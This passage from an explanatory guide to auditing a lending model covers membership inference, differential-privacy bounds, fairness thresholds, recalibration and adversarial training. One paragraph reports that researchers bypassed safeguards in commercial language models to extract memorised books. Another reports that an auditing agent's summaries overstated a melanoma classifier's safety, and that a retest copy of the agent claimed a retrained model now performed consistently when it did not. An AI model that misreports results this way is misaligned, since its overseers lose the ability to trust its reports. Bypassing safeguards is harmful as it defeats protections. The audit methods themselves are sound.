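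Drawing every comparison model's data from one pool can exaggerate the risk. Random halves of the same 20,000 loans differ less than independent samples would, so the bell curves are too narrow. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that using halves can cut the estimated variance by about half. By the paper's formula, an attack with a true AUROC of 0.60 would then appear to have one of 0.64. The paper's simplest correction doubles the estimated variance and requires no further training.

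### Cheaper methods

A tree-based loan model takes minutes to train, so this auditor can afford 256 of them. With a large neural network, the auditor may have to choose something cheaper:

- The offline version of LiRA uses only models trained without the record and asks whether the real model's prediction is unusually confident by comparison. The auditor can reuse these models for people who come up later. Carlini and colleagues found it at most 20% less sensitive than the full version at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.
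- RMIA, a newer attack, compares the record with many others and needs only a few comparison models. Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, a description of Meta's auditing software, report an AUROC of 0.57 with three. Offline LiRA reached 0.53 with seven, and full LiRA 0.61.
- Quantile methods need no comparison models. According to Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, they train a second model on non-members to predict the range of results that is normal for each kind of record. The auditor then flags records outside that range.

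Dodd and colleagues need only the losses on training and test records. The loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual outcome, so a low probability means a high loss. They count the test records whose loss is higher than that of nearly every training record. Without memorisation, about as many training records would have losses this high, so the shortfall probably consists of records the model memorised. Across ten kinds of image classifier, this count predicted LiRA's true-positive rate with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. For small language models, the ordinary AUROC of the losses predicted that rate better. Either measure shows how exposed the training data are overall but doesn't identify the people most at risk.

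### Why average accuracy misleads

The auditor of the loan model tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. LiRA correctly flags 20 of the members and wrongly flags one non-member. Since 20 of the 21 flags are correct, those 20 people are exposed with high confidence. Yet LiRA's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on members and on non-members, is only (2% + 99.9%) / 2, or about 51%, which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

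Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in published attacks. The simple attack based on confident predictions had a balanced accuracy of 59% but identified almost no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Another attack had a lower balanced accuracy, 53.5%, but identified 2.2% of members at the same false-positive rate. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate.

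The reliability of a flag also depends on what share of the people an attacker checks are members. In the auditor's test, half are. With the same error rates, 69% of flags would be correct if 10% were members, and only 17% if 1% were. Someone who runs the attack on a whole town would therefore mostly flag people who never borrowed, but someone who already suspects that a neighbour borrowed would learn a good deal from a flag.

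Even the true-positive rate is an average over people. Jälkö and colleagues cite a study in which, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of members on average but some individual records 99.9% of the time. To find people whose records are this easy to identify, the auditor has to attack many models trained with and without each record, because a single model gives only one result per person.

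### Differential privacy and epsilon

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's record can have only a limited effect on the result of training. Developers usually provide it by adding random noise during training, at some cost in accuracy. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, give the standard definition. For any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one person's record, and any set *S* of possible results, the training procedure *M* must satisfy:

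P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can affect the results. With an epsilon of 1, adding a record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely, and with an epsilon of 3, at most about 20 times. Delta (δ) is a very small allowance for exceptions to this limit.

An attack can test this guarantee. Let *S* be all the models that would lead the attacker to flag a certain borrower. The probability of getting such a model is the true-positive rate if the borrower was in the training data, and the false-positive rate (FPR) if not. The definition therefore requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, which rearranges to:

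ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Ignoring δ, the loan model's result gives a bound of ln(0.020 / 0.001), or about 3.0. But the false-positive rate is based on one wrong flag, and another sample might have had four or none. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence intervals run from 1.23% to 3.1% for the true-positive rate and from almost zero to 0.56% for the false-positive rate. Using the lowest true-positive rate and the highest false-positive rate in those intervals, the bound falls to ln(1.23 / 0.56), or about 0.8.

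If the lender had claimed an epsilon of 0.5, this result would refute the claim, but it could neither refute nor confirm a claim of 2. An attack can establish only a lower bound on epsilon, and a better attack might raise it. The lender added no noise in training, so its model has no guaranteed upper limit on epsilon, and the true value could be far above 3.

### How many non-members to test

The bound rises quickly with more non-members, even if the attack works no better:

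| Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Epsilon from the raw rates | Supportable bound |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 20 of 1,000 | 10 of 10,000 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 200 of 10,000 | 10 of 10,000 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 200 of 10,000 | 100 of 100,000 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

With 1,000 non-members, even if the attack had flagged 20 members and no non-members, the bound would be only 1.2. *UniAud* (2025) points out that the sample size limits the bound even when every guess is right. For 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, that limit is about 5.6. An auditor who wants to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% should therefore test at least 10,000 non-members, enough to expect about ten false positives.

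The auditor must also fix the threshold beforehand or choose it on separate records, since the best of a hundred thresholds will look good partly by chance. The intervals treat the guesses as independent, although all of them concern the same trained model. Melis and colleagues include a method that accounts for this dependence.

Published epsilons need careful reading. By default, Melis and colleagues' software reports the largest upper end of a 95% interval across hundreds of thresholds. This suits a company that wants a cautious estimate of its risk, but refuting a privacy guarantee requires the lower end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), a review of differential privacy audits, found that some give no interval.

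### Recent attacks and faulty privacy software

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) argues that earlier studies exaggerated the danger by attacking models that overfitted their training data. It compares ordinary neural networks with versions trained to avoid overfitting. The loss ratio in the table is the average loss on test records divided by the average loss on training records.

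| Model | Loss ratio | Test accuracy | Members identified at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Images, ordinary training | 71.0 | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| Images, less overfitting | 1.9 | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| Images, also pretrained on other data | 1.4 | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| Shopping records, ordinary training | 1.7 | 94.9% | 4.5% |
| Shopping records, less overfitting | 1.2 | 93.2% | 0.8% |

Comparing versions of one model by their loss ratios takes little compute. The ratio is less reliable for comparisons across datasets. For example, the ordinary shopping model had a lower ratio than the second image model but exposed more people. None of these models was tree-based, so the lender can't use the table to estimate its own risk.

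Jebreel and Sánchez also made the attacker choose a threshold without seeing the real model's training records. For the second image model, at a much stricter threshold chosen this way, 91% of flags were correct when 10% of candidates were members, falling to 67% when only 1% were members. These figures are a fair estimate of what an outsider could do. An auditor looking for the worst case can still use the true membership labels, which Chen and colleagues call audit mode, as long as the auditor states this in the report.

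The flagged people also changed a great deal between training runs, although the ranking of records by risk was more stable. The lender therefore shouldn't assume that protecting the 20 people flagged in one test would solve the problem.

Attacks are still improving. The newest, described in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), raised the true-positive rate by more than 25% at low false-positive rates. For the loan model, a 25% gain would mean 25 identified members instead of 20.

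A mathematical privacy guarantee holds only if the software implements it correctly. Cebere and colleagues examined 12 open-source libraries for differential privacy and found 13 violations. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ by one record, with the same random noise both times. If a step that should be independent of the data gives different results, the program is leaking information. The tool also measures how much the extra record changes the input to each noise-adding step and compares this with the maximum used to set the amount of noise. For instance, a program might add enough noise to hide a $10,000 difference in income when one borrower can change the total by $100,000. Membership inference alone would take a great many runs to find such a fault, and the auditor still wouldn't know which step to repair.

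### Text that language models have memorised

The lender's assistant could expose its training data more directly, because language models sometimes reproduce training text word for word. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book in long, nearly exact passages, compared with 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. The researchers had to get around safeguards in the Claude and GPT models, but not in the other two. They told the companies 90 days before publishing, and at the end of that period the method still worked on some of the systems.

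These are the most striking results, and they can't be used to rank the models because the settings differed. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised, and most of their experiments with eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Models memorise more of a text the more often it appears in the training data, according to research summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). A borrower's payslip probably appears only once, so a model may memorise less of it than of a famous book, which may appear many times.

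The same summary cites an argument that some tests overstate memorisation because their prompts contain clues. If a prompt gives a borrower's name and employer, a model may guess the borrower's work email address even if the address was not in its training data. The auditor can check for this by giving the same prompts to a model that was not trained on the lender's data. Only details that the assistant gets right more often than that model are evidence of memorisation.

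### The dispute over membership tests on language models

Many published membership tests on language models measured the wrong thing. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular benchmark whose members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and whose non-members date from after 2023. A simple classifier using only the words in each article, without access to the language model, identified 94.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. That was far better than any published attack, so a high score on this benchmark may show only that an attack can tell old articles from new ones.

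Wang and colleagues built a cleaner test using models whose developers had published the shuffled order of the training data. They took a model partway through training and compared text it had already seen with text it would see later. Six attacks had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51, none significantly above chance. The standard error was 0.013, so the test could have missed a very weak signal, but not one as strong as those reported earlier.

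Stronger membership inference attacks work better on language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 comparison models and ran LiRA on language models with up to a billion parameters. Under normal training conditions, the AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. In one experiment, training a model twice on half as much text raised it from 0.62 to 0.74. Membership tests on language models can therefore be valid, but the strong ones cost far more than most auditors can spend.

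*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best attacks averaged an AUROC of 0.68, and carefully selected mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text. Deliberately mismatching the two groups moved AUROCs by up to 0.42. Even 0.68 may be too high, because the researchers excluded non-members that shared many phrases with the training data, while members could share phrases with other training documents and look familiar for that reason. Wang and colleagues criticise an older benchmark for a similar filter. A classifier given only the text did no better than chance on the matched groups, but it couldn't have detected this kind of familiarity.

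A model may have memorised text even if a membership inference attack performs poorly against it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attack identified a training example and how easily they could extract it, so the auditor has to test for both membership inference and extraction.

If the lender plans to train its assistant on old chats, the auditor can avoid the dispute with a test that has to be set up before training. The auditor invents 2,000 borrowers with random account numbers, adds 1,000 of them, chosen at random, to the training data and holds back the rest. Because the choice is random, the two groups can't differ systematically in date or style. If the assistant ever produces one of the 1,000 account numbers, it is very unlikely to have guessed it. The test measures the exposure of invented people, and Jälkö and colleagues warn that real records may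 be more or less vulnerable, so the auditor should make some of the invented borrowers as unusual as the lender's most unusual customers.

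## Turning findings into fixes

The checks produced six findings for the lender, and some of the fixes undo other fixes. The auditor therefore keeps a findings register, a table that tracks each problem from the first evidence to the final retest.

### Recording and ranking the findings

Each entry starts with the measured result, the data and model version behind it, and the acceptance criterion the system failed. The auditor then assesses how badly the problem harms each person, how many people it affects and how certain the evidence is. Sorting problems by harm per person, then by number affected, is safer than scoring each factor from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores. With equally certain evidence, multiplying would rank a trivial problem for everyone (1 × 5) level with a ruinous one for a few (5 × 1). Certainty then determines whether the next step is a fix or more evidence.

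Assume that the lender does use the scores to set prices. The first half of its register could look like this:

| Finding | Evidence | Effect each month | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scores overstate flagged borrowers' risk | 28% predicted, 22% actual | 2,000 borrowers overpay by about $300 each | High, but reviews may explain half the gap |
| 2. Reliable group B borrowers face more reviews | False-positive rate 27.3%, against 15.0% in group A | 212 extra needless reviews | High |
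| 3. The mix of borrowers has changed | Self-employed share up from 20% to 50% | About 480 extra mistakes | Moderate until the outcomes arrive |
| 4. Applicants can avoid review | Search freed 79 of 440 flagged defaulters | Up to 79 unreviewed defaulters | High that they can, unknown whether they do |
| 5. Scores reveal past borrowers | LiRA identified 20 of 1,000 members, with one false flag | About 2% of training records exposed | Moderate |
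| 6. Reported performance was inflated | AUROC 0.82 reported, 0.72 live | Nobody directly | High |

The order depends on how the lender uses the model. If the lender stopped using the scores to set prices, the first finding would drop down the list. The sixth finding harms nobody directly, but the lender should fix it first, because any model retrained on the same table will have the same fault.

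### Finding the cause

To find a cause, the auditor changes one suspected factor at a time and measures how much of the problem remains. For manipulation, the auditor repeats the search with the loan purpose frozen. Suppose 31 of the 79 defaulters can still escape review by overstating their income, while the other 48 need to change the purpose. The lender then needs a different fix for each field.

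Based on the equation for the false-positive rate, the difference in recorded default rates accounts for 9.6 points of the fairness gap (24.6% − 15.0%), and the model's different performance for group B accounts for only 2.7. Before concluding that the 9.6 points reflect a real difference between borrowers, the auditor checks whether staff recorded defaults the same way for both groups.

### Fixing leakage and changed data

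To fix the evaluation leakage, the developers delete the reminder count and retrain the model. This takes little time, and the logs have already proved the leak. The fix gives the lender a test result it can trust, but it is unlikely to improve live performance much, because the corrected test and the deployed model both gave an AUROC of 0.72.

For the changed mix of borrowers, the easiest fix is to retrain on the old loans with the same weights that the auditor used to estimate the error rate. This helps a simple model that had to compromise between the two kinds of borrower. It may do little for a flexible tree-based model, which can already learn a separate pattern for each. Reweighting also can't correct for a change in how self-employed people repay, because that change appears only in new loans, which take a year to mature. Until then, the lender can retrain on an early signal, such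 as a payment 60 days late, or send more self-employed applicants to human review.

Developers of image models can also use augmentation, which means altering the training images to imitate the conditions the model will meet, for example by blurring them or changing their brightness. The original labels usually stay valid, because a darkened picture of a tumour still shows a tumour.

### ModelAuditor

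*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, an agent that tests medical image models on altered data. The user supplies a trained model and some data, then answers questions about where the model will be used. Two copies of the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet debate which metrics and which of 22 simulated changes suit that setting. Software applies the chosen changes to a tenth of the data and measures the model's performance. The agent then writes a report and recommends augmentations for retraining. An audit takes 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop and costs about $0.50.

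In the first demonstration, the agent audited a prize-winning melanoma classifier for use with smartphone photographs in rural clinics. Modest changes in brightness cut the classifier's sensitivity (its true-positive rate) from 0.59 to 0.47. The classifier was also overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.11, and worked best when the lesion was centred and slightly enlarged. On a separate set of messier photographs, its AUROC fell by more than 15%, which is consistent with the agent's findings.

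But the agent wrote in its report that the classifier would miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting. At a sensitivity of 0.47 it would miss more than half, and even at 0.59 about two in five. A clinic that read only the summary would have underestimated the danger, so a person has to check the agent's prose against its numbers.

Kuhn and Buettner then tested whether the recommendations help. They trained four kinds of model to find cancer in tissue slides and tested them on slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. They compared no augmentation, a standard set of augmentations called AutoAugment, and the agent's choices. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy.

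| Model | Familiar conditions, no augmentation | New hospital, no augmentation | New hospital, AutoAugment | New hospital, agent's choices | Loss recovered by agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 98.9% | 87.1% | 91.8% | 95.3% | 70% |
| ResNet-152 | 99.0% | 88.5% | 93.5% | 94.9% | 61% |
| VGG-19 | 98.9% | 95.2% | 96.2% | 96.3% | 29% |
| Vision transformer | 98.3% | 73.8% | 86.4% | 88.4% | 60% |

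These figures imply that the recommendations recover 29% to 70% of the performance lost under a real shift. Kuhn and Buettner's headline result is only 15% to 25%, and they don't explain the difference. AutoAugment alone achieved 58% to 96% of the agent's improvement, so most of the benefit on these slides came from using augmentation at all.

The results for chest X-rays were similar. The agent's choices raised the AUROC at new hospitals by 2.6 to 5.5 points, but they beat AutoAugment by less than one point for every model. Tailored advice mattered more for skin lesions, where Kuhn and Buettner trained on images from Vienna and tested on images from Australia. The agent's choices raised the AUROC of all four models by 0.2 to 4.9 points, while AutoAugment lowered it for three of them, in one case from 80.1% to 68.5%.

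As a sensible precaution, the retest used a fresh copy of the agent with no information about the first audit. This copy examined the retrained vision transformer and concluded that the model could now perform consistently across scanners and preparation methods. But the model's balanced accuracy on the new hospital's slides was still almost ten points below its result under familiar conditions, which shows that a model can pass tests with simulated changes and still have trouble with a real one.

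Kuhn and Buettner also report that the agent's metrics always matched an expert checklist, though this is less impressive because the agent's instructions summarised the same checklist. They acknowledge that the tool handles only images, that a weaker language model might choose worse tests, and that no catalogue of simulated changes is complete. The lender couldn't use the tool on a table of loans, but its auditor can still copy the practice of testing the repaired model on data from somewhere new.

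### Stopping manipulation

The lender can verify the fields that applicants falsify, remove them from the model, or train the model to resist false values.

Nobody can easily verify a loan's purpose, so the developers could remove that field and measure how much the AUROC falls. Income is too useful to remove but can be checked. Suppose a stricter payroll check costs $3. Checking all 10,000 applications would cost $30,000 a month, far more than the $7,440 the lender would lose if all 31 defaulters overstated their income and escaped detection (31 × $240). The lender could instead check only applicants whose score would reach 0.20 if their real income were a sixth below the stated figure. If that is 1,000 people, the checks would cost $3,000 a month and would pay for themselves if they stopped at least 13 defaulters.

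Adversarial training does not require changing the form, and in FraudBench it helped when the test used the same attack as the training. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues tested whether this protection carries over to other attacks in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (September 2026). They used about 396,000 Lending Club loans and three kinds of model: logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer for tabular data. The attacks could change only six inputs that an applicant might influence, including income, loan purpose and postcode.

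The researchers trained each model on unaltered loans and on mixtures with 20% attacked loans, then tested every version against every attack. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision. The random corruption sets some values to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories. Projected gradient descent and its one-step version gave almost identical results. The table shows the transformer's true-positive rate.

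| Training data | No attack | Projected gradient descent | DeepFool | Random corruption |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unaltered loans | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |
| With projected gradient descent | 73.9% | 94.3% | 72.9% | 71.6% |
| With DeepFool | 72.2% | 71.1% | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| With random corruption | 72.5% | 62.5% | 46.7% | 70.3% |
| With all the attacks | 75.0% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% |

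Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that defences against one attack give a false sense of security, and they recommend training on a mixture of attacks. Their results support this conclusion, since training on random corruption, for example, left the transformer slightly more vulnerable to DeepFool than no defence. The same pattern appeared in an independent dataset from Prosper, another American lending platform, although the models there were worse at identifying defaulters.

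The most impressive figures in the table are the least believable. An applicant can always submit the form unaltered, so a competent attack can't increase the number of defaulters the lender catches. Yet the true-positive rate of the model trained on projected gradient descent rose from 73.9% to 94.3% under attack.

The likely reason is that the gradient attacks altered only defaulters' applications, so the model learned to treat the alterations as a sign of default. The share of good borrowers it correctly identified was exactly the same with and without the attacks. Niewzwaag and colleagues make a similar point about the fixed size of the changes. Real, honest applicants also round up their incomes, and a model trained this way might flag them. The results for training with DeepFool are more credible, because the true-positive rate under attack never exceeded the rate without one. This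 training raised the transformer's true-positive rate under DeepFool from 50.5% to 70.7%.

A lender should be cautious about the absolute numbers too. The models' AUROC without an attack was about 0.90, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 in the earlier study of Lending Club loans. An auditor would look for evaluation leakage before relying on a figure that high. The gradient attacks could also move a value by a tenth of its column's range. If the highest income in the data were $250,000, an applicant could add about $25,000 to their income, which a payroll check would often catch.

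None of the models was tree-based, so the lender has no direct evidence that adversarial training would protect its own. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with consistency rules and outside verification. Verification is the better first choice for two fields that a fraudster can change, because it works against any attack that depends on a false income.

### Recalibrating the scores

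Recalibration converts each score into a better estimate of risk without retraining the model. Three methods are common:

- Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to past outcomes. Here it gives new log-odds = −0.51 + 0.74 × old log-odds.
- Isotonic regression assumes no particular formula. It finds the set of default rates that fits the outcomes best while never falling as the score rises.
- Temperature scaling divides all the log-odds by one number, which for these loans is 1.06.

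If every loan had the average score of its band, the three methods would give these default rates:

| | Low band | Middle band | Flagged band | ECE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Actual default rate | 4.0% | 12.0% | 22.0% | – |
| Original scores | 3.0% | 10.0% | 28.0% | 0.023 |
| Platt scaling | 4.4% | 10.6% | 23.1% | 0.008 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.0% | 12.0% | 22.0% | 0.000 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.6% | 11.1% | 29.0% | 0.019 |

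Temperature scaling makes the flagged band worse. It can only move all scores towards 50% or all of them away from it. The scores that need correcting in this model are all below 50%, so the method would raise them all or lower them all, but scores should rise for safe borrowers and fall for risky ones. Temperature scaling suits neural networks that are overconfident about every answer.

Isotonic regression gets a perfect result because it was fitted and tested on the same loans. On a new month, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.006. With many narrow bands and few defaulters, isotonic regression can also fit noise, so Platt scaling is safer for a small lender. All three methods run in minutes, so run time is not a reason to choose one over another.

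The reviewers complicate this fix, because flagged borrowers default 22% of the time with review but might have defaulted 25% of the time without it. Prices should be based on the 22%, because that is the default rate the lender will face. Decisions about whom to review should be based on the 25%, or the lender might stop reviewing people who look safe only because reviewers had been helping borrowers like them. The lender therefore needs two sets of recalibrated scores, and it can fit the set for review decisions only if it lets a random sample of flagged loans through without changes.

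### Narrowing the gap between groups

If staff recorded postponed payments as defaults only in group B, the lender should correct the labels first. In the earlier example, 280 group A borrowers had postponed payments, and the model had flagged 120 of them. Counting all 280 as defaulters lowers group A's false-positive rate to 970/7,000, or 13.9%, so the measured gap grows from 12.4 points to 13.5. The lender shouldn't treat the increase as a failure, because a model retrained on the corrected labels will give higher scores to people like those 280, and the gap may then narrow.

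Changing the threshold works immediately. If the lender raised group B's threshold until the group's false-positive rate was 15%, the results would be:

| | Now | Higher threshold for group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Group B false-positive rate | 27.3% | 15.0% |
| Group B true-positive rate | 46.4% | 30.0% |
| Needless reviews in group B | 470 | 258 |
| Missed defaulters in group B | 150 | 196 |
| True-positive rate, all borrowers | 44.0% | 39.4% |

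So 212 reliable borrowers a month would avoid a needless review, and 46 more defaulters would get a loan without a review. The lender would gain slightly, saving $15,480 on reviews and losing $13,800 on defaults. The harm would fall on the 46 defaulters, some of whom a reviewer might have steered to a smaller loan. A 13-point gap in true-positive rates would also replace the gap in false-positive rates.

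Raising everyone's threshold is a poor substitute. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that cut group A's false-positive rate to 10% would still leave group B's almost 10 points higher, at about 20%. The model would also miss 94 more defaulters.

### The law on separate thresholds

American lenders can't set thresholds by race or sex. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* prohibits creditors from taking a prohibited basis into account in any system of evaluating creditworthiness, and from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. Age is a partial exception, because a scoring system may favour applicants aged 62 or older. The rule also prohibits neutral criteria designed as proxies to favour or disfavour a protected group, so lenders can't use postcode as a stand-in for race.

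Special purpose credit programmes used to offer a limited way round this. A company could reserve a programme for people who would probably be refused credit or get worse terms under its usual standards, and could require them to share a characteristic such as race. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the final rule issued in April, tightened the conditions, and according to the CFPB, creditors may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as the shared characteristic.

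Under the April rule, federal credit law no longer requires the lender to justify its existing gap. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau's supervisors now look for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A written policy with a separate threshold for one ethnic group would be direct evidence. Mortgage lenders can still face claims over the gap itself, because the Supreme Court accepts disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

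The lawsuit filed in October is the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. If the challengers win, disparate-impact claims may return. Thresholds based on race would probably remain illegal, because the ban on considering race in credit decisions is much older than the April rule.

In the European Union, the Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits treating people less favourably because of their ethnic origin when they seek services such as credit. If a group A applicant were sent to review with a score that would let a group B applicant pass, the group A applicant would have a strong complaint. The directive lets member states adopt measures that compensate for disadvantage, but a lender would need support in national law to rely on such measures. The rules on sex are similar, and in 2011 the Court of Justice struck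 down an exemption that had let insurers set premiums by sex.

Unlike the new American rule, European law also prohibits indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact. A European lender may therefore have to justify the gap in reviews but be unable to close it with separate thresholds. The amended AI Act allows limited processing of ethnicity data to detect bias, but it probably doesn't allow a lender to use ethnicity in each decision.

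In both places, the safest fix is a model that separates group B's defaulters from its reliable borrowers more accurately, with one threshold for everyone. For example, the lender could add rent payments as an input if many group B borrowers have short credit histories. Improving the model takes longer than moving a threshold, and it may not bring the gap below 5 points.

### Reducing training-data exposure

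The lender can release less information about each prediction or limit what the model learns from each borrower. Rounding the scores can fail to hide whether a borrower was in the training data. In the earlier example, a predicted risk of 38% was about 11 times as likely if the borrower had been in that data. Rounding to the nearest five points changes the score to 40%, which is about 19 times as likely if the borrower had been in that data. Releasing only the decision works much better. This borrower would usually go to review whether or not the model had trained on their record, so the ratio falls to about 1.2.

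Revealing only the decision doesn't give complete protection. Someone who can submit many altered applications can find where the decision changes and work out the score from that. The lender should also limit how many applications one person or broker can submit.

Training with differential privacy is the only one of these fixes with a mathematical guarantee. It also reduces accuracy, possibly more for unusual borrowers, because the model has few similar records to learn from. This lender's model reveals little of consequence, so withholding the scores from outsiders is probably enough.

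### Review, restriction, rollback and withdrawal

Some findings need action before the developers can repair the model. The lender has four options, all available within days.

Human review suits cases where the model is unreliable but people can do better. Reviewing all 10,000 applications would cost $600,000 a month and save at most $300,000, so the lender could limit extra reviews to self-employed applicants with scores just below 0.20. It should also measure the reviewers' mistakes, because Amsterdam's manual process was also biased.

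Restricting the model's use removes the harm it causes in one task and keeps its benefit in another. The lender could stop using the scores to set prices today and continue using them to choose which applications to review. That would end the overcharging while the developers work on calibration.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version. It works quickly if the latest update caused the fault and the lender has kept the old model, its pipeline and its threshold. It wouldn't fix the leakage here if the developers trained the earlier versions on the same table.

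Withdrawal means switching the model off. This would cost the lender only the $12,000 monthly surplus from its reviews, but the 440 defaulters whom the model now flags would lose the chance of a smaller loan. The lender should decide in advance which results would trigger withdrawal, because the people who built a model tend to put off withdrawing it.

### When one fix undoes another

The higher threshold for group B would lower the overall true-positive rate to 39.4%, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 42.4%. The lender's original claim that the model flags at least 40% of defaulters would go from proven to undecided.

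Recalibration can have a larger effect, but Platt scaling leaves the 12.4-point fairness gap unchanged if the lender still reviews the 2,000 highest scores. It never puts a lower-scoring application above a higher-scoring one, so the lender reviews the same people. The other two methods also never reverse the order of two applications, although isotonic regression can create ties.

If the lender instead keeps the threshold at 0.20 on the new scale, applications with an old score between 0.20 and about 0.23 no longer go to review. If there are 450 of these, including 85 defaulters, the true-positive rate falls to 35.5% and the 40% claim fails. Yet the lender is $1,500 a month better off, because it has stopped paying for reviews that didn't cover their cost. The 40% was the break-even rate for 2,000 reviews, and with 1,550 reviews that rate drops to 31%. The lender may reasonably change the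 criterion, but it has to do so before the retest and record the reason, because otherwise it could excuse any failure by changing the criterion afterwards.

Checking incomes can also affect fairness. The stricter check applies to people just below the threshold, and if many of them belong to group B, reliable borrowers in that group will avoid some delays but face new ones. Extra reviews of self-employed applicants raise the same concern if more of group B's applicants are self-employed.

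According to Owotogbe and colleagues, attempts to make a system more robust can reduce its accuracy, fairness, privacy or explainability, or raise its cost. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* gives the clearest measurement of one such conflict, between privacy and robustness. It studies attackers who try to reconstruct people's faces from a face-recognition model. Across several defences, each percentage-point reduction in successful reconstructions came with a loss of between 0.31 and 5.4 points of accuracy on adversarial inputs, depending on how large the adversarial changes were.

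To test whether this link was causal, the researchers trained a model to rely on patterns that people can't see and that small changes easily disrupt. The share of successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%, and the model became easier to fool. The link probably exists because, when a model recognises faces by features people can see, an attacker can use the model to rebuild those features.

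These were image models, and the attackers had full access to them, so the figures don't apply to a table of loans. The study also found that a model could memorise nearly all its training labels and still resist reconstruction. Membership inference and reconstruction therefore measure different risks, and a fix for one needs testing against the other. If the lender adopts private training, its auditor should repeat both the manipulation test and the privacy test.

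Because of these interactions, the order of the fixes matters. Retraining changes every score, so a lender that recalibrated first would have to do it again. The lender should first correct the labels, remove the reminder count and loan purpose, and retrain once. It should then recalibrate the new scores and choose the threshold last.

### Retesting the repaired system

All the fixes are based on the audited month, so it can't provide an independent test of them. The auditor retests the system on the next month of loans to mature. If the developers adjust the system again after seeing the result, the next attempt needs another month of loans. The register should record how many attempts it took to pass.

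The auditor also repeats the checks that the old model passed. For manipulation, the auditor runs a new search against the new model, because resubmitting the 79 old applications isn't enough.

The comparison between the old and new models is slightly unfair because reviewers had already helped some of the borrowers the old model flagged. Borrowers flagged only by the new model got no such help, and their defaults count in its favour. The lender can avoid this by running the new model silently beside the old one and not intervening in a small random sample of the loans that either model flags.

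Some criteria also let a model pass only if manipulation barely reduces its performance. With 1,000 defaulters, the interval for the true-positive rate stays at or above 40% only if the model flags at least 431. A new model that flagged 440 could miss only nine of those because of manipulation and still pass. The auditor can combine two or three months of loans to narrow the interval.

Even a successful fix leaves some risk, and one named person should be responsible for it. That person needs the authority to pay for further work or switch the system off. The consequences can be large: Owotogbe and colleagues cite fines under the AI Act of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for companies that breach a provider's obligations. The second half of the lender's register could read:

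| Finding | Fix | The retest must show | Remaining risk | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated risk | No pricing by score until recalibrated | Flagged borrowers' predicted and actual default rates within 3 points | Calibration fails if borrowers change again | Head of pricing |
| Gap between groups | Consistent labels, better inputs, one threshold | False-positive rates within 5 points | The gap may remain above 5 points | Chief executive |
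| Changed borrowers | Extra reviews now, retraining on new loans later | Error rate of at most 25% | No final outcomes for a year | Head of lending |
| Avoided reviews | Remove loan purpose, check incomes near the threshold | At least 40% of defaulters flagged under a new attack | Tricks outside the two tested fields | Head of fraud |
| Exposed records | Outsiders see decisions only | Attack on decisions identifies no more members than chance | Repeated queries, staff access to scores | Data protection officer |
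| Inflated performance | Retrain without the reminder count | Test and live AUROC within 0.02 | Other columns that staff overwrite later | Head of modelling |

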